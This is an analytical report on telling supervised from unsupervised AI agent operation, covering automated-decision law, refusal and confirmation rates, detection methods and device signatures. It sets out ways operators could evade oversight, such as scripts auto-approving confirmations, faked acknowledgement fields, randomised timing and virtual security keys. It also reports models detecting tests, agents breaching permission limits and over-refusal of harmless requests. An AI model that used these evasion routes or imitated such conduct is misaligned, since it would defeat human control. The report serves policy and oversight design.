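The UK has since replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on automated decisions came fully into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, but organisations that make significant ones must tell the people affected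 and let them obtain human intervention. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for public bodies, interprets the required human review as timely, meaningful, competent and more than a token gesture.

Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it allowed ministers to make regulations listing cases that do or do not count, which could turn part of the standard into fixed rules. The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A clerk who approves every decision without reading it has that opportunity, so the decisions would not count as entirely automated.

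California's rules are more specific. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, sets out the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
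- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The state's privacy agency had first proposed a broader rule. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. That would have covered many lenders who rely on credit scores. The agency dropped that provision in May 2025 after widespread criticism, so the rules don't cover a decision if a loan officer properly analyses the score along with other information. In the EU, the score could still count as an automated decision if low scores nearly always led to refusals.

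Meeting California's conditions exempts businesses from the rules, which gives them a reason to do so. But according to the National Law Review, the work will probably fall on fairly senior staff, since a reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome. This makes the exemption more expensive than if businesses could hire people just to click "approve".

### A feature or a standard

The table applies each test to a clerk who approves whatever the software proposes without reading it, assuming the law covers the call or decision.

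| Test | Deciding fact | Result for the clerk who does not read |
|---|---|---|
| US courts before 2021 | A person launches each call | Human |
| US Supreme Court, 2021 | The equipment uses a random or sequential number generator | The clerk is irrelevant |
| EU, after the SCHUFA case | The outcome draws strongly on an automated result | Probably automated |
| UK, general rule | A person is meaningfully involved | Probably automated |
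| UK, intelligence services | A person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence | Human |
| California | A reviewer understands the output, analyses it and has authority | Automated |

A technical criterion is relatively easy to check, because an engineer can inspect a dialler for a number generator without considering what any clerk was thinking. However, the unwanted texts Duguid received were just as automatic, even though they came from a database rather than a number generator. A similar rule for AI agents might require human approval whenever the model has a tool called "send payment". A server could check the list of tools, but a company could avoid the rule by renaming the tool or having the agent pay through the bank's website. Technical criteria also become outdated; Duguid's lawyers called number generators "senescent" technology, and the Supreme Court answered that only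 Congress could update the Act.

The standards of involvement come closer to the purpose of human oversight, but applying them takes evidence and time. Collins received the last of the 206 calls in October 2015, and the court ruled in December 2018, after both sides had exchanged evidence. The SCHUFA complaint dates from October 2018, and the EU court answered the German court's questions more than five years later. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a guide from the law firm Kennedys, advises British companies to keep clear records of how they carry out human review. Those records will help an investigator later, but they may not be available to a server that has to decide at once.

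Before the invoice agent runs, a company could document that a clerk has the training and authority California requires. To meet the remaining condition, the clerk has to review and analyse the agent's output for every decision.

How often lenders followed the score mattered in the SCHUFA case. The rejection rates that Hsu and colleagues would check in approval logs give similar evidence about a clerk, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose the agent gets 98% of invoices right, its errors are independent, and a careful clerk catches every one. That clerk would still approve 50 invoices in a row about 36% of the time (0.98^50), while a clerk who reads nothing would always do so. A run of 50 approvals is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, but a run of 500 would be strong evidence.

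Data protection law can work despite this uncertainty, partly because classifying a decision as automated does not necessarily prohibit it. Often the organisation must explain the decision and let the person contest it, and a human can reconsider a loan that software wrongly refused. Under a refusal rule, by contrast, the server has to block the action or allow it. A wrongly blocked payment reaches the supplier late, and the money from a wrongly allowed one may be gone before anyone examines the records.

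## What the model can see and be trained to refuse

A refusal trained into the model would apply in every harness that uses the model. But the model would have to recognise from its input, which is text and sometimes images, that nobody is supervising.

### What reaches the model

Each request from the harness usually begins with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the provider or the company that built the agent. The rest consists of messages labelled "user", the model's own earlier replies, and tool results such as the contents of the inbox. The serving stack joins these parts into one sequence, with markers showing where each part starts and its label. The model cannot see the clerk's desk, and it has no access to the time unless the harness writes it into the text or provides a tool for checking it.

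Whoever programs the harness decides what goes under each label. The "user" label marks requests in the conversation, which can come from a person, a timer, a script or another agent. Developers themselves use software to simulate users in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, describes mental health tests that do this over long conversations.

Timestamps are no more reliable. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, by giving the model a deadline and tools to check the time and wait. The time was simulated, with budgets of up to a year. A company could use the same technique to make 2 a.m. look like mid-morning. Even a real 2 a.m. timestamp is weak evidence of autonomous operation, since some people work at night.

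A statement that someone is supervising has the same weakness. Suppose the system prompt for the invoice agent includes the sentence "A clerk is watching this session and will stop any bad payment." The model receives the same words whether or not a clerk is watching. It could send a message to check whether anyone is present, but a script can reply "yes".

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by their source, so that a user's message can't override the system prompt. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on tests of this ranking. This training would help a provider stop users from cancelling a rule, but it only determines whose instructions the model follows. If the developer's instructions contain a false claim about supervision, the model has no way to check it. The provider could put a reliable statement about supervision in the system prompt, but it would first have to find out by some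 other means whether the model is supervised.

The table shows what the model might receive in the six versions of the invoice job.

| Version | Message labelled "user" | Fact missing from the message |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed payments | "Approved" | The clerk checked the invoice |
| Unread approvals | "Approved" | The clerk did not read the invoice |
| Nightly run | "Pay whatever is due" | A timer sent the message |
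| Backlog | "Clear this month's backlog" | The manager has left for a meeting |
| Voice user | "Pay the second invoice" | The accountant is following each step |
| Two agents | "Pay invoices 301 to 340" | Another agent wrote the message |

### Telling people from simulated users

A model might still notice that a message doesn't sound like a person. Several research groups have studied this, mostly because developers test chatbots on simulated users and want the simulations to be realistic.

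*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender, then generated 3,549 more with three kinds of simulated shopper. The simplest was a language model with written instructions, including a reminder that real users are usually not verbose. Another also saw three similar human conversations at each turn. The third was fine-tuned (trained further) on the human conversations.

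The researchers asked a small Gemini model to sort the conversations into human and simulated. With instructions alone, it was right 57% of the time, barely better than the roughly 54% it would have scored by always answering "human". After fine-tuning on labelled examples, it was right 99% of the time. A much simpler program that looked only at single words and pairs of words reached 92%, so the simulated shoppers could be identified largely by their vocabulary.

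The 99% applies to the kinds of simulator the classifier had trained on. When Meshi and colleagues trained it only on the simplest simulator and tested it on the fine-tuned one, accuracy fell to 47.6%, and it recognised only about 4% of the simulated conversations. Training on the fine-tuned simulator and testing on the simplest one gave 97.8% accuracy. A developer could therefore train a model to spot crude imitations, but a company that wanted to avoid refusals could switch to a better simulator.

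Other studies fit this pattern. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that a detector almost always recognised ordinary assistant models told to play a user, which scored between 0 and 3% for human-likeness, against about 90% for real people. However, a model the researchers trained specifically to play users matched real people in the variety of words in its opening messages, while GPT-4o fell well short. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), which gave people and simulated users almost identical tasks, also found consistent differences between them.

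People find the distinction difficult too. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 participants looked at pairs of online discussions, one real and one simulated, and picked the real one 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Most models in these experiments are now old, and a current one might do better without special training. But the simulators will improve too, and short messages will remain hard. The conversations in *ConvApparel* averaged between three and four turns, while an invoice agent may receive a single four-word instruction.

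A more basic problem is that even a perfect detector would only identify who wrote a message, not whether anyone is supervising the work. The manager who set up the nightly run wrote "Pay whatever is due" personally, so the message would pass as human every night for years, even with nobody watching. An employee who is watching closely might paste in a request that another model drafted, and the detector would flag it as machine-written. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models can sometimes recognise which family of models they are talking to, but an agent that recognised its user as another agent still wouldn't know whether a person was supervising them both.

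### What training can teach

To train a model to refuse, a developer shows it many situations along with the right response to each, which may be to proceed, to ask or to refuse. This works if situations that call for different responses look different to the model, but supervised and unsupervised situations often look the same to it.

Suppose that a model receives the message "Pay the invoices due today" 1,000 times, with identical surrounding text, and that a person is supervising in 900 of those cases. If the model refuses a share *r* of the requests, the expected errors are:

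false refusals = 900*r*

missed cases = 100(1 − *r*)

Refusing every request produces 900 false refusals, refusing none produces 100 missed cases, and refusing half produces 450 false refusals and 50 missed cases. Further training can change the refusal rate *r*, but it can't teach the model to pick out the right 100 requests, because nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other 900.

A rule about actions avoids this difficulty. The model writes the tool call, so it has the payee and the amount before any money moves. The developer can label every example of a bank transfer the same way, whether or not a person is watching.

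### Confirmations and refusals at OpenAI

The closest measured precedent comes from OpenAI's agents for using websites. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI sorted the first agent's tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. For example, the agent had to ask the user before buying a pair of shoes and had to refuse to trade stocks.

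OpenAI first ran the model without these safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and the user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) covers a more capable successor, which asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI warned that this figure is an underestimate, because a large fraction of the recorded failures were evaluation errors. The agent did better on critical actions, asking before 99.9% of high-stakes communications and before every financial transaction and permission change.

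The agent's refusals were less reliable. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for an o3-based version of Operator released only two months earlier. Developers evidently can't assume that a refusal will carry over to a newer model, even a more capable one.

The confirmation rates have changed little since then. The table includes the figures for later models from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

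| Agent or model | All actions that need confirmation | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI (2025) first reported 94% for the o3 version of Operator, then gave 92.1% for the same model in the ChatGPT agent card. The percentages cover only cases where the model should have asked, so a model that asked before every action would score 100%.

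OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with and without a confirmation policy, which is a passage of instructions about when to ask for confirmation. The tests used realistic workplace software, but with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions that made mistakes likely. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. Sol therefore depended heavily on the policy to avoid unauthorised transactions, and Astra depended on it much less.

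Developers can change some of that text. OpenAI trains its models to follow a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions, but lets developers who build on GPT-5.6 customise when the model asks for confirmation. A rule that had to bind those developers would need to be in the text they can't edit or in the model's training.

All these scores come from artificial situations, which newer models are better at detecting. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although such models might be expected to behave better in tests. Models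 with better test scores still tended to do better in practice. The confirmation rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many payments a company's agent would make without confirmation.

### The cost of over-refusal

Training a model to refuse some tasks can make it refuse harmless ones too. OpenAI deliberately made the first Operator cautious, and on a standard set of chatbot requests it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. An agent that often refuses ordinary requests may be worse than no agent for a company with a month of invoices to pay.

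Better training can reduce both needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests, because the evidence of harm is usually somewhere in the conversation or the proposed action. On OpenAI's tests for agents, the o3 version of Operator cut needless refusals from 30% to 13%, while refusing more of the high-stakes financial tasks it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones.

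A model lacks much of the evidence it would need to apply a rule about supervision, so a cautious model would have to rely on superficial signs. It might refuse requests that are terse, repetitive or sent at odd hours, which would burden people who happen to write or work that way. A company determined to run an agent unsupervised could get around these refusals by sending chattier messages.

Trained refusals also give little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because others can train the refusals away.

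### Drawing the line by consequence

Given these limits, a developer could restrict an agent's actions rather than try to detect autonomy. The model would refuse certain actions, or ask before taking them, whether or not anyone seemed to be supervising. OpenAI's confirmation policy already works roughly this way, and a rule based on the classes of action that Hsu and colleagues propose would too.

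The main advantage is that the rule depends on something the model can observe. A $4,200 payment looks the same to the model in the nightly run as in the reviewed version, so one rule can cover both. The rule can also still apply when the model is told to work alone. When testers told dots never to ask permission, OpenAI found weaknesses in how the agents sought confirmation, and updates to the confirmation policy mitigated these in the scenarios it tested.

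Whether users should be able to waive such a rule is a separate choice. OpenAI sets out its models' intended behaviour in its Model Spec. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a recent revision moved the control of side effects to the principles that users can explicitly override. That is reasonable for a product whose user bears most of the risk, but a legal limit on autonomous agents would need to rank above the user's wishes.

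The model has better information about an action than about its consequences. A payment on a forged invoice can look the same as a payment on a real one, and deleting a folder is harmless only if a backup exists. A rule can account for this by treating whole classes of action as risky, but this causes more interruptions.

A model can be trained to ask for confirmation or to refuse, but neither fully replaces a test for human control. If the model asks, the question goes to the "user", and a harness can automatically answer "yes". All six versions of the invoice job could then continue, including the nightly run. If the model refuses every bank transfer, as the early Operator was supposed to, an automatic reply won't help, but the careful clerk can't use the agent to pay anyone either. OpenAI's Watch Mode paused the agent on sensitive websites when the user became inactive, but it relied on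 information from the product around the model.

Drawing the line by consequence would also let an agent run for months without supervision, as long as each action stayed below the threshold. That may be acceptable to people who mainly fear serious mistakes, but probably not to those who share Bengio's concern about systems that pursue goals, since such a system could make progress through steps that each look harmless.

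Small actions can also add up to a large loss. If the invoice agent must ask before any payment over $1,000, it could still pay 60 invoices of $900 each, or $54,000 in total, without asking. A limit on the running total would catch this within a single run, but the next run may start with an empty history, and the model would count from zero again. Other harms are difficult to total. An agent might disclose one unimportant detail about a supplier in each of 30 emails, and together the details could reveal the terms of a contract.

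OpenAI found some evidence that agents keep to their limits less well as a series of tasks gets longer. It gave dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one, and often changed the agent's permissions without announcing the change. The agent had to work out its limits from business records and earlier decisions. With five tasks in between, 8.6% of the samples contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten in between, the share was 19.7%. No sample contained a severe violation.

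More tasks give the agent more opportunities to go wrong, but if every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise the share from 8.6% to only about 14%. The agent may have become less careful as the series went on, though the extra increase could also be chance. In a separate test, dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed their permissions partway through a task. This suggests it is better to state a limit in the text wherever possible than to leave the agent to infer it.

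Even with a stated limit, the model can't count payments made in conversations it never receives. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. A similar system on the provider's servers could add up the 60 payments even if the agent made each one in a separate run.

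## What the serving stack can observe or demand

A provider's servers receive information that never reaches the model. Each request includes credentials that identify an account and usually a label naming the software that sent it, and the server's clock records when the request arrives. But none of this directly shows whether anybody is supervising an agent. It doesn't even show how many people are involved, since a company can run a whole department's agents on one account.

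A provider could enforce a rule against autonomous operation by looking for patterns in this traffic, sorting customers by the software they use, or demanding evidence that a person is present.

### The timing of requests

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate human from autonomous activity mainly by its timing. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026 and became famous within days because agents there seemed to be founding a religion and publishing manifestos against humanity. Li wanted to know how much of this came from people telling their agents what to post.

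Agents used Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source harness with a timer called a heartbeat. Under Moltbook's default settings, the timer woke an agent every four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post. An agent left to its timer should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments should make the intervals uneven. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

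CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (mean gap)

Suppose one agent's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours apart. The mean gap is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.02. Another agent's posts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 15 hours apart, perhaps because its owner spent an hour prompting it and then went to bed. The mean is again 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 6.4 hours, so the CoV is about 1.6. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

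The calculation needs at least five posts per account, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had that many. It classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. None of the six viral stories that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

Li had no accounts whose operation was already known, so the main check on the method was indirect. A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to Li. The restart reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts.

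The check is weaker than it sounds. The start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart, and the 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% in the main classification. In another passage, Li says the timer-driven agents returned before the human operators did. Even if the irregular accounts did return first, every owner had to log in again, so an early return mostly shows that the owner had noticed the restart.

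Li also compared timing with the wording of posts, such as promotional language, and with features of the agent owners' Twitter accounts, such as follower count. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li concludes that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement. But one or more of them may not capture human involvement at all, and the study has no independent evidence to show which explanation is right.

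The measure's dependence on a default timer seriously limits its use in a refusal rule. An invoice agent that starts whenever a supplier emails a bill would run unattended at irregular times, while a clerk who starts work at nine every morning might look like a timer. On Moltbook, four automated accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on one day. Days of silence followed by a burst produce a very high CoV, so these accounts would have looked human if Li had not limited the calculation to posts.

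The method is also slow. Five posts at four-hour intervals take 16 hours, and by then an invoice agent could have emptied the account. A refusal rule would also give people a reason to make their automated agents' timing look human, which they could do with a few lines of code that add random delays. Li argues that an operator would find it laborious to imitate a steady heartbeat by hand, but that applies to a human posing as an automated agent, not to an agent posing as a human.

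### How rare cases produce false refusals

Suppose a provider builds a detector that flags 90% of unattended sessions and 5% of attended ones. If 5% of sessions are unattended, then 10,000 sessions include 500 unattended and 9,500 attended. The detector flags 450 of the unattended sessions and 475 of the attended ones. If the provider refuses every flagged session, slightly more than half of its refusals are mistakes.

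In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are unattended, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

share of refusals that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

The same detector gives very different results as *p* changes.

| Unattended sessions | Correct refusals per 10,000 sessions | Wrong refusals per 10,000 sessions | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
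| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |

If 5% of sessions are unattended and the provider wants only one refusal in ten to be wrong, it has to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5% while still detecting as many unattended sessions. The Moltbook study can't show whether timing could achieve that, because its error rates are unknown.

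False alarms also accumulate for each customer. If the errors are independent, a clerk who supervises 20 sessions a month has a 64% chance of at least one wrong refusal that month (1 − 0.95^20). In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on people whose ordinary habits look automated.

A provider could reduce the problem by using the detector to decide when to ask for confirmation. Somebody in each of the 475 attended sessions would then spend a few seconds answering, and the 450 unattended sessions would stop because nobody answered. This only works if a script can't answer.

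The provider could also apply the detector only where unattended use is common. Unattended sessions are probably uncommon in a chat window and much more common in a channel built for software, so it is useful to know what kind of software sent a request.

### Sorting by client software

Anthropic tried to draw a line of this kind in 2026, though its purpose was to control costs. Subscribers to its Claude models pay a flat monthly fee, while companies that build their own software normally pay for what they use through an API, a channel for programs. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) explains that agents put pressure on the flat fee because they can consume computing resources far faster than people can. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reports that some people on plans costing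 $20 to $200 a month were running agents that used hundreds or even thousands of dollars' worth of computing beyond what they paid.

In January, Anthropic began blocking outside programs that used a subscriber's login while posing as Claude Code, its own coding agent. The label on a request is easy to fake, so the company had to look for other signs of these programs. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that Anthropic's filters automatically banned some users' accounts in error, and that the company was reversing the bans. In April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans to run OpenClaw and similar harnesses.

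On May 13 Anthropic announced a compromise, due to start on June 15. The subscription would still cover "interactive" use, which meant chatting with Claude in a browser or working with Claude Code in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. "Programmatic" use would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan, and would be charged at API prices. It included third-party apps, agents built with Anthropic's software kit, and `claude -p`, a command that lets a script send Claude a single prompt.

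Critics objected that the rule really depended on whose software the customer used, although the names suggest a distinction between people and programs. *The Subsidy Was Never About You* (2026), a post by Kilo, which makes a competing tool, quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's complaint that "interactive" now meant "using an Anthropic front-end". Anthropic would count use as programmatic even if a person at a terminal typed each instruction through `claude -p`, read the answer and decided what to do next.

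Kilo had a commercial interest in the dispute, but the code editor Zed is a clear example of the same problem. Zed (2026) told its users that they could keep their subscription limits by running Anthropic's official program in a terminal inside the editor. Running Claude Code through the editor's own agent panel, which connects to it by an open protocol, would use the new credit instead. A programmer could supervise the same agent equally closely in either window.

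The opposite error was also possible, since a programmer could give Claude Code a long task in the terminal, go to lunch and still count as an interactive user. The distinction is fairly sharp and a server can usually apply it, but it fails in both directions as a test of human control. It was better suited to its actual purpose because, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic's own tools are designed to reuse text that the servers have already processed, which makes them cheaper to serve than many outside harnesses.

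Anthropic withdrew the plan just before it was due to start. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) quotes the company as saying "Nothing changes for now". According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), some plans have included monthly API credits since October 7. These credits cover the software kit and `claude -p` when the customer runs them with an API key. If the customer signs in with a subscription instead, both still draw on the subscription's limits, so the same command can be billed differently depending on the credentials it uses.

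Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* requires developers who build products on Claude to use API keys, and bars them from routing their users' requests through subscription logins. It also bases the advertised limits on "ordinary, individual usage". A server can check which credentials a request carries, but whether usage is ordinary is a matter of judgement.

If Anthropic's distinction became a refusal rule, it would treat all six versions of the invoice job alike. The company processing the invoices runs the agent in its own harness, so every version counts as programmatic, even the one in which a clerk checks each invoice. Misclassifying that version is tolerable in billing, because the customer pays more and keeps working, but a refusal would stop the clerk's work altogether.

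A provider that writes the client software can also program it to report whether its window is open and whether anyone has touched the keyboard.

### Watch Mode and its replacement

OpenAI's Watch Mode relied on this kind of control. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, worked through a browser that OpenAI hosted, and its user followed along in OpenAI's chat window. When the browser reached a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank or email account, Watch Mode switched on for the rest of the run. According to OpenAI, the agent then paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI listed Watch Mode as a safeguard against mistakes, misuse, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page are meant to hijack the agent.

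Watch Mode combined a presence check with a version of the recency test. If the agent had been using a bank's website, Watch Mode would have stopped the backlog version of the invoice job soon after the manager left for the meeting. But inactivity is an imperfect sign of absence. Someone reading a long invoice may not touch the mouse for several minutes, and someone who keeps scrolling may not be paying attention.

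OpenAI has since retired the product. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* states that the agent "is no longer available" and directs customers to ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released in July 2026, for longer tasks. The page still includes the old description of Watch Mode. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that the agent in OpenAI's earlier Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes, and quotes OpenAI's promise that the new tool can "stay with a project for hours if needed".

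ChatGPT Work has its own browser, which runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a task can continue after users close their computer or turn off their phone, and suggests reconciling invoices as one use. The browser pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. The guide doesn't mention a pause for inactivity.

For these tasks, OpenAI in effect now checks for the user's approval instead of the user's presence. Users can let ChatGPT open every website without asking, though OpenAI advises against it. Even then, ChatGPT asks them to confirm consequential actions such as payments.

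The change makes commercial sense, but it lets the user be away while the agent reads, compares and fills in forms. A regulator could require providers to bring back the pause for inactivity, since OpenAI has shown that a provider can build one. The requirement would be much harder to impose on a harness that someone other than the provider wrote.

### Google's confirmation field

Google's computer-control tool has to work with other companies' harnesses. Google's developer guide *Computer use* describes a setup in which the developer's program sends screenshots to Gemini, Google's model, and carries out the actions Gemini returns, such as a click at certain coordinates.

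A safety system on Google's side can attach a decision to the action. It may allow the action, block it, or mark it `require_confirmation`, which means that the program should ask the user first. The system has seven categories of sensitive action:

- financial transactions
- changes to sensitive records, such as health or financial ones
- emails and other messages
- new accounts
- changes to files and other data
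- cookie banners and privacy prompts
- legal terms and agreements.

If the user agrees, the developer's program sets a field called `safety_acknowledgement` to true and returns it with the result of the action. Google's servers receive the field but not the user's click, so a program that never asked anyone can send the same value. In Google's sample code, the function meant to obtain confirmation prints a message and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for a reply. The function is a placeholder, and Google tells developers to prompt the user, but a program that used it unchanged would approve the agent's actions without asking anyone.

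A second gap is that the response asking for confirmation already contains the coordinates of the click. If the click is on a bank's "send" button, a carelessly written program can make the payment first and handle the acknowledgement afterwards. Even if Google's servers required the acknowledgement field before continuing, they could only stop the next step. A block also depends on the developer's program, since Google's guide leaves it to that program to halt. To prevent the payment, the server would have to withhold the action until it had evidence of approval.

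Developers can also switch off some of the categories. Google's example turns off the category for changes to data so that an agent can archive old log files without interruption. This exception is sensible for log files. Because the setting is part of the request, Google receives a record of it, so the server could enforce a legal rule against disabling certain categories, such as financial transactions. The acknowledgement would still depend on the developer's honesty.

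The useful part of Google's design is the classification, which happens before the action and doesn't rely on the harness. The confirmation needs evidence that the harness can't fake.

### Signatures from a device

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys and security keys, can supply stronger evidence. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer, and many phones and laptops have equivalent hardware built in. When a person registers the device, it creates a private key, which it keeps and uses to make signatures, and a matching public key, which it gives to the server to check them.

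WebAuthn normally signs people in to websites, but a provider could use it to protect a payment by the invoice agent:

1. The model writes a tool call to pay $4,200, and the server holds it back.
2. The server creates a challenge, a piece of data that combines a new random number with the payee and the amount.
3. The clerk's device asks for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge, along with a record of whether somebody touched it and whether it verified who they were.
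5. The server checks the signature with the public key and releases the tool call.

The harness can pass these messages along, but it can't produce the signature without the private key, and it can't reuse an earlier signature because each challenge is new.

A valid signature proves that a device with the registered key answered this challenge. If the device works as designed, the signature also shows that somebody touched it at the time. Anyone at the desk could have done that, so a fingerprint or PIN is better evidence of identity, although colleagues can share a PIN.

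However, most security keys have no screen, so the clerk has to trust the computer's display. A faulty or rigged harness could show a payment of $42 while requesting a signature for $4,200. The provider could reduce this risk by showing the payment on its own web page or phone app. It would need such a page or app anyway, because WebAuthn ties each credential to a particular website or app.

Software can also imitate a hardware security key. Developers use virtual keys to test websites, and a company could register one and let a script operate it. To prevent this, the provider can demand attestation, in which a certificate from the manufacturer identifies the type of device. But many passkeys that synchronise between phones and laptops don't provide such a certificate, so a strict rule would force some customers to buy new hardware. Even a genuine key doesn't prove that a person is present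 if it needs only a touch, since a small motor can press the button. Requiring a fingerprint or PIN makes this harder, but it also means more effort for everyone else.

These tricks all take deliberate work, whereas Google's acknowledgement takes one line of code. Device signatures would therefore be most useful against companies that drift into unattended operation because it is convenient. They would do less against a company determined to evade the rule, and nothing against one that ran an open model on its own computers, where it could remove the check.

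The provider also has to decide how long a signature stays valid. If one touch opens a 30-minute session, the manager can touch the key, start the backlog and leave. At one payment every 20 seconds, the agent could make 90 payments before it needed another touch. Requiring a signature for every payment prevents this. The table shows what that would mean for the invoice job, assuming genuine hardware and no tricks.

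| Version | Could the server get a signature for each payment? |
|---|---|
| Reviewed payments | Yes |
| Unread approvals | Yes |
| Nightly run | No, because nobody is there at 2 a.m. |
| Backlog | No, once the manager has left |
| Voice user | Only if the accountant can operate the device |
| Two agents | Only if the request reaches a person, such as the employee who instructed the intake agent |

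These results are close to those of the approval test, but the server can now check them without relying on what the harness reports. The nightly run and the backlog would have to stop unless the rule also accepted a signature given in advance, as with signed payment mandates. The accountant may be unable to press a sensor even when in full control of the work.

Signing every payment also takes time. If the agent pays 40 invoices in an afternoon, the clerk has to touch the key 40 times, and can do so without looking at any of the invoices.

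## Approvals given without review

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people approve a dangerous action when an agent asks them to. Anthropic published it to explain why its coding agent, Claude Code, would by default stop asking users to approve most actions.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, worked in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

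The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier stopped 937, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only 6 that the testers had stopped. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
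|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, so adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did worse on the 116 commands that the classifier missed, where a second check was most needed, than they did overall. They stopped 6 of these, but at their overall rate they would have stopped about 16.

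The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and some of the decline may reflect who was still working after 50 prompts.

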